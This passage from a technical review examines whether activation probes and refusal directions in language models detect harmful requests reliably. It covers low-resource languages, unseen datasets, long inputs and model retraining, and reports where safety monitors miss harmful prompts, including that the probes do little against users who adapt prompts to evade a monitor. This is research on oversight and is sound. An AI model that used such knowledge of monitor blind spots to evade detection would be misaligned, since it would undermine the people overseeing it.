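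A downward shift can't fully explain this pattern. In this example, it would also reduce refusals of harmless requests, from 6.7% to 0.1%. In the actual models, those refusals rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones. Part of the rise comes from Yoruba, where Qwen refused 39.8% of harmless requests, and part may come from the automatic grader, which tended to overcount refusals. Weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests in some languages probably contributes as well.

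Aziz and colleagues also measured margins directly, as the gap $|g(x) - \tau|$ between their ten-direction classifier's score and its threshold. They measured them after an intervention that added the harm direction to prompts the classifier labelled harmful and removed it from the rest. The table gives average margins for low-resource prompts. Scores are scaled differently in each model, so only values in the same column are comparable.

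| Prompts | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, newly refused | 0.460 | 0.551 | 0.394 |
| Harmful, still answered | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.319 |
| Harmless, newly refused | 0.342 | 0.353 | 0.419 |
| Harmless, still answered | 0.526 | 1.120 | 0.703 |

In all three models, prompts with the wrong outcome were closer on average to the classifier's threshold than prompts that the intervention corrected or left correct. The pattern is strongest in Gemma, where the classifier had mislabelled 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered after the intervention. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of such prompts as harmful, so a small margin can't be the reason the model answered those.

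These margins come from the researchers' classifier, so they don't measure distance to the model's own refusal boundary. The intervention also depended on which side of the threshold a prompt was on, so the classifier's mistakes affect the outcome. The comparison doesn't include high-resource prompts, so it can't show that low-resource requests have smaller margins in general, and the downward shift in harm scores is better evidence for that.

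## Whether probes generalise to new kinds of requests

Developers usually train a probe on public prompt sets and then apply it to requests from other sources. Near-perfect separation of the training sets is weak evidence that the probe will work on those requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested each probe on held-out prompts from the same two sets and then on three sets not used in training, including Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and questions. The table gives the range of results across the seven models.

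| Harmful training set | Accuracy on the same sets | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 4.8–11.0% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

A probe can fail on new prompts for different reasons, which need different fixes. Harmful prompts may still score higher than benign ones, but the scores may have shifted relative to the threshold. The direction that separates harmful from benign prompts may differ from the one in the training data. Or the probe may have detected something other than harm from the start, such as phrasing.

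| Failure | AUROC on the new prompts | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| moved threshold | stays high | set a new threshold |
| wrong direction | falls, though a probe trained on the new prompts does well | train on more kinds of request |
| wrong concept | depends on whether the other feature still coincides with harm | train on prompts where the two come apart |

### Moved thresholds

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so the "accuracy" that Wang and colleagues report for them is the share of prompts flagged as harmful at a fixed threshold. As with refusals in low-resource languages, that share can fall sharply while AUROC stays the same. The table again uses scores with d' = 3 and a threshold midway between the two means, but then shifts both classes by two standard deviations.

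| Shift in both classes | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 6.7% | 0.983 |
| down by 2 | 31% | 0.02% | 0.983 |
| up by 2 | 99.98% | 69% | 0.983 |

A probe that catches 31% of the harmful prompts in a new set may therefore still rank them almost perfectly.

A harm probe can rank new kinds of requests well even when its threshold is wrong for them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B and set its threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that threshold, it flagged 26% of JailbreakBench's benign prompts, yet it separated those prompts from JailbreakBench's harmful ones with an AUROC of 0.933.

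Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Some of this drop may come from how the threshold was set rather than from the change of dataset. The probes had trained on all of XSTest, and probes tend to give exaggerated scores to the prompts they trained on, so a threshold based on those scores would be too high for any new prompts. At the default threshold, where a probe estimates a 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, the probes caught 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

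A shifted threshold can't explain most of the results in Wang and colleagues' table. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread and the harmful mean is higher, any threshold flags a larger share of harmful prompts than of benign ones. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts in HarmBench than of the benign ones in Dolly. The best result in the table, 41.7% of AdvBench against 14% of Dolly for Llama-3.1-8B, corresponds to a d' of about 0.87 and an AUROC of about 0.73. The probes might separate harmful prompts better from Alpaca, which they seldom flagged, but Alpaca was in the training data.

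### Why other studies report high AUROC on unseen sets

Llorente-Saguer's probes, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, had mean AUROCs above 0.95 on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The study measured how well the probes ranked harmful requests above benign ones, not how well they classified requests at a fixed threshold. The unseen harmful sets also resembled AdvBench, since all three consist largely of short, direct statements of a harmful goal.

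*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this resemblance can matter. Fomin collected 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, benign prompts and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes for someone else), and merged two that were nearly the same. Fomin then trained a probe on 16 of the remaining 17 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they came from different ones. In three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

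The Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench requests when Fomin left only AdvBench out of training, and 42.8% of HarmBench requests when Fomin left out only HarmBench. Leaving out both reduced accuracy on the two sets together from 71.1% to 44.6%. The probe's success on one harmful set evidently depended on training on a similar one.

Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 different probes, so it reflects both ranking errors within each test set and shifts in scores between probes. If one probe gives all its prompts low scores, its harmful prompts can rank below another probe's benign ones, even if each probe ranks its own test set well. The best thresholds for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that such shifts were common.

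In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) also left out one dataset at a time, but scored each harmful set separately against a common pool of benign prompts. The table shows results for probes at the last token.

| Model | HarmBench AUROC | HarmBench TPR at 1% FPR | AdvBench AUROC | AdvBench TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 24.2% | 0.983 | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.891 | 31.0% | 0.987 | 60.8% |
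| Gemma-4-12B | 0.851 | 16.8% | 0.980 | 21.0% |

The probes ranked most HarmBench prompts above most benign ones, but a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms would miss more than two thirds of the HarmBench prompts. Gemma's AdvBench result is the most surprising, because if the harmful and benign scores each followed a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.98 would give a TPR of 72%, and the measured value was 21%. The benign pool mixes several sources, and a small group of benign prompts with unusually high scores may have determined the threshold.

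### Directions that differ between datasets

A probe along a fixed direction separates harmful from benign prompts less well when the difference between them points in a different direction in the new data. If activations scatter equally in all directions, d' is multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the new difference of means.

David and Fomin computed a separate malicious direction for each source of attacks. In Gemma, the average cosine similarity between these directions was only 0.18. If a direction had a d' of 3 on its own source, it would have a d' of 0.54 on another, which gives an AUROC of 0.65.

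Combining sources helps because the parts they share add up and the rest partly cancels. If $k$ directions of equal length all have a cosine of $c$ with each other, their average has a cosine of

$$\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,c}}$$

with a further direction of the same kind. For $c = 0.18$ and $k = 8$ this is 0.34, which would raise the AUROC to 0.76. David and Fomin measured 0.74 for a direction fitted to all sources except the one they tested. (The close match is partly luck, since d' = 3 is an assumption.) In Llama and Qwen, the same test gave 0.93 and 0.96, so the direction was already similar across sources in those models.

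The difference-of-means method was partly responsible for the probe's poor generalisation on Gemma, since logistic regression on the same model's activations averaged an AUROC of about 0.92 on the held-out datasets.

Changing the prompt can also bring the directions closer together. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. In Gemma, the average cosine similarity between directions from different sources rose from 0.18 to 0.90. TPR on HarmBench rose to between 45% and 62% in the three models. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved average AUROC about as much, so the improvement in ranking didn't depend on what the labels meant. But meaningful labels helped at strict thresholds. In Llama, average TPR at 1% FPR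 rose by 19.6 percentage points with "malicious" and "benign" and fell by 8.4 with "A" and "B".

### Probes that detect phrasing, vocabulary or source

Wang and colleagues argue that probes mostly learn superficial patterns. To test this, they trained probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in the harmful prompts while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original phrasing, most of the false alarms disappeared. In the table, Alpaca is the benign training set.

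| Model | Harmful training set | Harmless rewrites flagged | Paraphrased rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

This is good evidence that familiar phrasing is enough to trigger these probes, but weaker evidence that they ignore harm. A harmless rewrite could score well below the harmful original and still be above the threshold, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the original scored higher. They also didn't paraphrase the harmful prompts. If the probes missed paraphrased harmful prompts too, the low false-alarm rate on harmless paraphrases would only mean that the probes rarely flag unfamiliar phrasing.

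Phrasing could also explain the results on unseen sets. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca is mainly instructions. A probe that separated questions from instructions would do very well on held-out prompts from these two sets. It would miss the prompts in AdvBench, which are instructions, and flag the questions in Dolly, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood. Wang and colleagues didn't test this particular explanation.

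If probes partly learn to tell questions from instructions, that could also explain why two studies disagree about XSTest. Wang and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on its safe questions and attribute them to alarming words. Schwarz's thresholds, for directions fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca, flagged at most 1.2% of the same questions. A probe trained on harmful questions would tend to classify XSTest's questions as harmful, whereas one trained on harmful instructions would tend to classify them as benign. Alarming words alone don't explain such a large difference between the studies.

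Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short phrases. These were 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sets, and most scored above 95%. Because word counts nearly solve this task, a probe's high accuracy on it can't show that the probe detects anything deeper. The probe may still do so, since two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons.

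The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. The probes therefore seem to have failed because of what they learned from their training data. That data had no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so probes were not penalised for relying on phrasing. Schwarz's matched pairs did include such prompts, and probes trained on those pairs separated held-out pairs well.

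A probe can also use the source of a prompt as a shortcut. Fomin trained a linear classifier to predict which dataset an activation came from, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset.

Removing information about the source dataset did not make the probe generalise better on average. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset and retrained the probe. Average accuracy on datasets left out of training fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. The effect varied widely, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one set of prompt injections and falling by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that identify an attack.

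### Layer, token and pooling

Wang and colleagues read the last token at the last layer, whereas Llorente-Saguer used max-pooling at a layer chosen on validation data. The choice of layer probably explains little of the difference in their results. When Wang and colleagues repeated one test at three layers in each of three models, the probes caught 23% to 33% of AdvBench at the first layer, 32% to 46% at the middle layer and 34% to 43% at the last. A validation set from the training sources would not have helped them choose between the middle and last layers, since accuracy on such prompts was at least 99.5% at both.

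Fomin's results agree for harmful requests. The probe on Llama caught between 42.8% and 45.5% of HarmBench at all five layers tested when it read the marker that closes the user's message. Reading the last token of the whole prompt instead made a much larger difference than changing the layer, and raised the share caught at the final layer to 65%. The activation at that token also reflects whether the model is about to refuse, which may help the probe catch requests that the model does refuse. But the same change reduced the share of malicious emails caught in another dataset from 71% to 29%.

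Probes often generalise better when they use more of the prompt. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested several probes on conversations where mistakes could have serious consequences, a broader category than harmful requests. Probes that combined all tokens did best on unseen datasets, and last-token probes consistently did poorly. The best probe still caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes on the same task. Their scores ranged from 0.885 to 0.996 in distribution and fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on an unseen dataset, where a linear probe averaged over all tokens scored highest, at 0.774, and the two last-token probes scored 0.687 and 0.686.

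David and Fomin likewise found that combining positions raised Llama's average AUROC on datasets left out of training from 0.898 to at least 0.920, the result from simply averaging the positions. A small neural network had the highest AUROC, at 0.934.

Nonlinear probes at a single position did not generalise better than linear ones in two tests. In Wang and colleagues' test on Gemma, a small neural network flagged harmless rewrites about as often as linear classifiers did. In Fomin's test on Llama, a neural network had a pooled AUROC of 0.841 on datasets left out of training, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression. A more flexible boundary can also fit the quirks of the training datasets more closely.

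#### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied a change in prompt length instead of topic. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only short prompts. They set the thresholds using a separate set of short prompts, then tested the probes on requests surrounded by large amounts of code.

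| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| highest score per head, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| highest attention-weighted average over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a 900,000-token prompt almost hides a 90-token request, which makes up one ten-thousandth of the tokens. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum reduces the effect of isolated high-scoring tokens and still preserves the signal from a short request.

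This probe therefore generalised to long prompts without training on any. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources. The windowed probe, however, missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included such attacks. Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods do little to stop people who adapt their prompts to evade a monitor.

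### Controls for a claim about separability

A high AUROC is evidence that a probe will work on new requests only if the test rules out simpler explanations. A text-only baseline measures how much of the result the wording alone can produce. It should use the same training and test prompts as the probe, including the prompts from new sources. Tsatsos used XSTest to train linear probes on four base models and, for comparison, a classifier that used only short character sequences from the prompt. The table gives their AUROCs.

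| Classifier | XSTest, unseen prompt types | OR-Bench, toxic against hard benign |
|---|---|---|
| text only | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text by at least 0.15. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama the confidence intervals overlapped. The XSTest results alone would have made the Llama probe look much better than it was on new prompts. (Reusing these probes on retrained models is a separate question.)

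Testing a probe on held-out prompt types prevents it from succeeding by recognising near-copies of its training prompts. XSTest has ten types of safe question, such as homonyms and historical events. Tsatsos held out each type together with its unsafe contrasts, so that the probe couldn't learn from one what an alarming word meant in the other. Holding out whole datasets is a stricter test, because the prompt types in a dataset usually share a style. Fomin's result for AdvBench and HarmBench suggests holding out similar datasets together.

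Pairing harmful prompts with matched benign ones, such as Schwarz's, prevents a probe from succeeding by detecting only the topic. The test should include these pairs even if the training data has none, and the threshold should be set on other data. The false-alarm rate on the matched benign prompts then shows whether the threshold still works on them.

Control labels are used to test whether a probe, or the method of training it, responds to something unrelated to harm. Shuffled labels can't reveal that a probe relies on a prompt's source or punctuation. A more useful test for reliance on source is whether the harm probe's score separates two harmless datasets.

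Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this test on two probes for Vicuna-7B:

| AUROC for separating | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| harmful from benign prompts in JailbreakBench | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| two harmless datasets | 0.866 | 0.792 |

The early-layer probe separated two harmless datasets better than it separated harmful requests from benign ones, so Alotaibi and Ahmed describe it as largely a topic detector. The middle-layer probe was much better at detecting harm, but its scores still differed considerably between the two harmless datasets. Such a difference can change the threshold the probe needs, even when it ranks harmful prompts well within each dataset.

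## Whether the boundary survives retraining of the model

Developers often train a model further and replace it with the result. A probe fitted to the old model's activations may not work on the new one, and refitting it means collecting labelled prompts and extracting activations again. Developers also want to know in advance whether further training will weaken a model's refusals, and some researchers have tried to predict this from geometry.

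### The cosine rule

Retraining can change the direction that separates harmful from benign requests. To measure the change, a researcher runs the same prompts through the original and retrained models, subtracts the mean activation on benign prompts from the mean on harmful ones at the same layer in each, and takes the angle $\theta$ between the two resulting directions, called the rotation. The angle is meaningful only if the coordinates of the two models correspond, as they roughly do when one model was trained from the other.

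As with directions from different datasets, if activations in the new model scatter equally in every direction, the old direction's d' is the new direction's d' multiplied by the cosine of the angle:

$$d'_{\text{old direction}} = \cos\theta \cdot d'_{\text{new direction}}.$$

After a rotation by $\theta$, the old direction therefore keeps $\cos\theta$ of the separation, or 87% at 30° and 50% at 60°. If the new direction has a d' of 3 (an AUROC of 0.983), the old one has an AUROC of 0.967 after a 30° rotation and 0.856 after 60°. Tsatsos derives this rule as a reference point for measurements, not as a model of real activations.

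### Probes reused on eight successors

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with XSTest prompts and applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's own chat model, made from the base by instruction tuning. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average AUROCs on prompt types absent from the probes' training data. "Share kept" is the d' of the reused probe divided by the d' of a probe trained on the successor.

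| Successor | Rotation | Old probe on base | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor | Share kept | $\cos\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
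| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The reused probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, with AUROC changes between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, which the probes were not trained on, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The results don't rule out a modest loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval on XSTest extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the training splits share most of their prompts.

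The old probe's AUROC stayed level partly because harmful and benign requests were easier to separate in the successors. In all eight, a new probe did better than the old probe had done on the base model, and this easier separation offset some of the loss from rotation. The clearest example is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, where the old probe gained 0.027 in AUROC, the largest gain in the table, but captured only 88% of the available separation.

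Rotations of this size would also lower AUROC only slightly under the cosine rule. Given the average AUROCs of the new probes, the rule predicts AUROCs of about 0.83, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.93 for the old probes on the four distilled models. The first is 0.04 below the AUROC on the corresponding base model, and each of the others is within about 0.02 of its base-model AUROC.

In the distilled models, the probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more separation than the rule predicts. This is weak evidence against the rule, because the difference is clearly above zero in only one of the four families. In the instruction-tuned models, the difference was positive in two families and negative in the other two.

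#### Rotation of unrelated directions

To test whether the 35° rotation meant that distillation had changed how the model represents harm in particular, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Three of the labels recorded whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The other 35 came from every way of splitting the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four.

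Distillation rotated the harm direction slightly more than the directions for all 35 group splits in three families, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. It rotated the direction for prompt length more than the harm direction in every family. Rotations of 30° to 35° therefore seem to be a general effect of this distillation. However, the 35 splits are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because their directions all combine the same eight group averages and span at most seven dimensions.

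Further training doesn't always rotate the harm direction much. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared four base models with published models trained from them by reinforcement learning alone, one per base. Each pair had almost the same activations, and their harm directions had a cosine of at least 0.999, so the comparison couldn't show whether a probe still works after the activations change.

#### More false alarms at the old threshold

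A probe's old threshold may no longer work after retraining, even if its AUROC is stable. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's hard benign prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A developer who reused a probe and its threshold would therefore get a similar ranking of requests but block more harmless ones.

The probes' high false-alarm rate and their smaller lead over a text-only classifier on OR-Bench also raise doubts about what the probes detect. Tsatsos concludes that they respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. If so, the part of the signal that survives retraining may also partly reflect how harmful a request sounds.

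### The 73° rotation in Gemma-3

Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on smaller models, using the difference of means under max-pooling. The table compares each base model's direction with the instruction-tuned model's own direction, both tested on the instruction-tuned model. The share kept is calculated from the AUROCs, assuming Gaussian scores.

| Family | Rotation | AUROC, base direction | AUROC, own direction | TPR at 1% FPR, base direction | TPR at 1% FPR, own direction | Share kept | $\cos\theta$ |
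|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.597 | 0.643 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.754 | 0.827 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.175 | 0.751 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

In Gemma-3, the base direction's AUROC was 0.057 lower than that of the model's own direction. At a 1% false positive rate, a monitor using the base direction would catch 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 75.1% for one using the model's own direction. The harm signal was still there, since a new direction recovered it. Llorente-Saguer leaves open why Gemma-3 differs from the other families.

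The cosine rule predicts an AUROC of about 0.72 for a 73° rotation, far below the measured 0.922. However, the measured TPR is only about half the 0.37 that Gaussian scores with an AUROC of 0.922 would give. Some benign prompts probably scored unusually high along the old direction, and a handful would be enough to raise the threshold.

A large rotation doesn't always reduce AUROC. The harm directions of the instruction-tuned and abliterated Llama-3.2 models were 42° apart, but both had an AUROC of 0.988 on the abliterated model. The cosine rule predicts 0.95 for the instruction-tuned model's direction.

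The angles in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because an angle depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring angles. Without this step, the cosine for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across training splits, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. Llorente-Saguer compared directions without rescaling, so a few large coordinates might account for part of the 73° angle. The loss of AUROC doesn't depend on how the angle is measured.

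### Why uneven scatter breaks the rule

The cosine rule assumes that activations scatter equally in all directions, and real activations don't. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix within each class in the new model, $w$ the old model's direction and $u$ the new model's, both with length one. The standard deviation of the scores along $w$ is $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, so the share of separation that the old direction keeps is

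$$\frac{d'(w)}{d'(u)} = \cos\theta \cdot \sqrt{\frac{u^\top \Sigma u}{w^\top \Sigma w}}.$$

The rule holds only when the square root equals 1, that is, when the scores scatter equally along both directions. If they scatter less along the old direction than along the new one, the old direction keeps more than $\cos\theta$.

For example, suppose the old direction is a mixture of $u$ and one perpendicular direction $p$, and the scatter along $u$ is uncorrelated with the scatter along $p$. The share kept then depends on the angle between the old direction and $u$, and on the ratio of the scatter along $p$ to the scatter along $u$.

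| Scatter along $p$ relative to $u$ | 17° | 35° | 73° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 94% | 52% |
| 1 (the cosine rule) | 96% | 82% | 29% |
| 2 | 85% | 58% | 15% |

If prompts don't vary along $p$ at all, even a 73° rotation leaves the separation between the classes unchanged, because the scatter shrinks as much as the gap. In this simplified picture, the 70% of the separation that Gemma-3 kept corresponds to prompts varying about 0.31 times as much along $p$ as along $u$. If prompts vary twice as much along $p$ as along $u$, a 35° rotation removes over 40% of the separation.

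The share can also exceed 100% if the old direction is closer to the Fisher discriminant than the new difference of means is. That may be why the base direction did better than the model's own in Qwen3.5, although the difference was only 0.001 and could easily be noise.

A trained probe also doesn't usually point along the difference of means. Tsatsos compared the weights of the old probes and new probes trained on the distilled models and found cosines of 0.67 to 0.77, lower than the 0.82 to 0.86 for the differences of means. Two regularised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree, so these cosines don't measure rotation either.

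Computing the angle also takes at least as much work as testing the old probe directly, because it requires labelled prompts and their activations in the new model. A developer can use the same data to measure the old probe's AUROC and false-alarm rate.

### Whether a rotating refusal direction means weaker refusal

Fine-tuning can also rotate the refusal direction, which affects the model's behaviour, whereas harm directions concern what a probe can read. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction during instruction fine-tuning in three models and found that it drifted steadily in all of them. Most of the drift came early, often within the first pass through the data. The paper suggests, explicitly as a guess, that this drift contributes to the loss of refusals.

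*RefusalGuard* (2026) considers two ways besides rotation that fine-tuning could weaken refusal. The refusal directions could stay in place while harmful prompts activate them less strongly, or the updates for the new task could push activations along those directions as a side effect. A cosine between the old and new refusal directions would not detect the weaker activation at all.

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, compared the rotation of refusal-related directions with the model's behaviour in two training runs of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One run used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the other trained the model against adversarial prompts that the researchers kept updating. At each checkpoint, they measured the largest principal angle between the subspace spanned by the three leading refusal-related directions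 and the corresponding subspace at a reference checkpoint early in the run.

| Training | Largest angle at the end | Attack success at the reference | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised | 53° | 64.0% | 57.8% |
| adversarial | 43° | 0% | 25.0% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that the amount of drift doesn't explain robustness, because the run with more drift ended up less robust. But the guess in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* would predict that result too, so the comparison alone doesn't count against it. The changes within each run are a more useful test. Attack success didn't rise in the supervised run despite a 53° rotation, but it rose by 25 points in the adversarial run with a smaller rotation.

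The angles are hard to interpret. A single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation that Lan and colleagues measured, so the second and third directions are weak. The largest of the three angles may mainly reflect those weak directions. The refusal directions also came from different candidate sets in the two runs.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a better set of measurements for this question. At each checkpoint, it measures the refusal direction's length and its cosine with the original direction to show how the geometry changed. It then removes the current direction and records how much refusal falls, which tests whether refusal still depends on that direction.

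### The Geometric Fragility Score

A more ambitious aim is to predict the loss of refusals before any fine-tuning takes place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a score for this purpose, which they compute from an aligned model and its base model. They collected last-token activations for 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts in both models. At each layer $\ell$, they then used contrastive principal component analysis to find the direction

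$$v_\ell = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} v^\top\big(\Sigma_\ell^{\text{aligned}} - \alpha\,\Sigma_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)v,$$

where the two matrices are the covariances of the activations in each model. This favours directions along which activations vary much more in the aligned model than in the base model. With the chosen $\alpha$ of 100, the expression is positive only if the variance in the aligned model is more than 100 times as large.

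The Geometric Fragility Score adds up a contribution from each of the $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\;|d_\ell|\;\big(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big).$$

- The factor $\ell/L$ gives later layers more weight. The weights add up to $(L+1)/2$, so a deeper model gets a higher score if everything else is equal.
- $|d_\ell|$ is the d' between harmful and benign prompts along $v_\ell$, without its sign.
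- In the last factor, $r_\ell$ is the difference of means between harmful and benign activations, which the paper uses as the refusal direction. The factor is 1 if $v_\ell$ is perpendicular to $r_\ell$ and 0 if they are parallel.

A high score therefore means that harmful and benign prompts separate strongly, in late layers, along a direction other than the usual refusal direction. It isn't obvious why this should make refusal fragile. A model that didn't separate the prompts at all along $v_\ell$ would score 0, the lowest possible fragility, although it would have little basis for refusing selectively. Lee and colleagues say their results don't show that the cosine term itself protects a model.

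The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the formula's weights add up to 16.5, and the model's score of 1.597 averages less than 0.1 per unit of weight. That is surprisingly small for a model in which $v_\ell$ separated held-out prompts by 3.23 standard deviations. The scores in this ranking may be averages rather than sums, in which case a deeper model wouldn't automatically score higher.

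#### What the score predicted

Lee and colleagues ranked 16 models. The four trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, scored highest, from 2.13 to 2.33. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored lowest, at 0.16.

They then fine-tuned seven models on seven increasingly large sets of harmless instructions and measured how often each model complied with 50 harmful requests. Five of the models had complied with at most 10% of such requests before fine-tuning, and these five are the fairest test of the score.

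| Model | Score | Compliance before | After the smallest set | After the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 68% |

The paper's main predictive result is that Gemma, which had the lowest score, was the only one of these five models below full compliance after training on the largest set. By chance alone, the lowest scorer would be the exception one time in five. Gemma also reached 100% compliance after each of the five intermediate sets, so the result depends on the largest set alone. Three training runs on that set gave compliance rates between 48% and 80%. Even a model that complies with 68% of harmful requests has lost most of its refusals.

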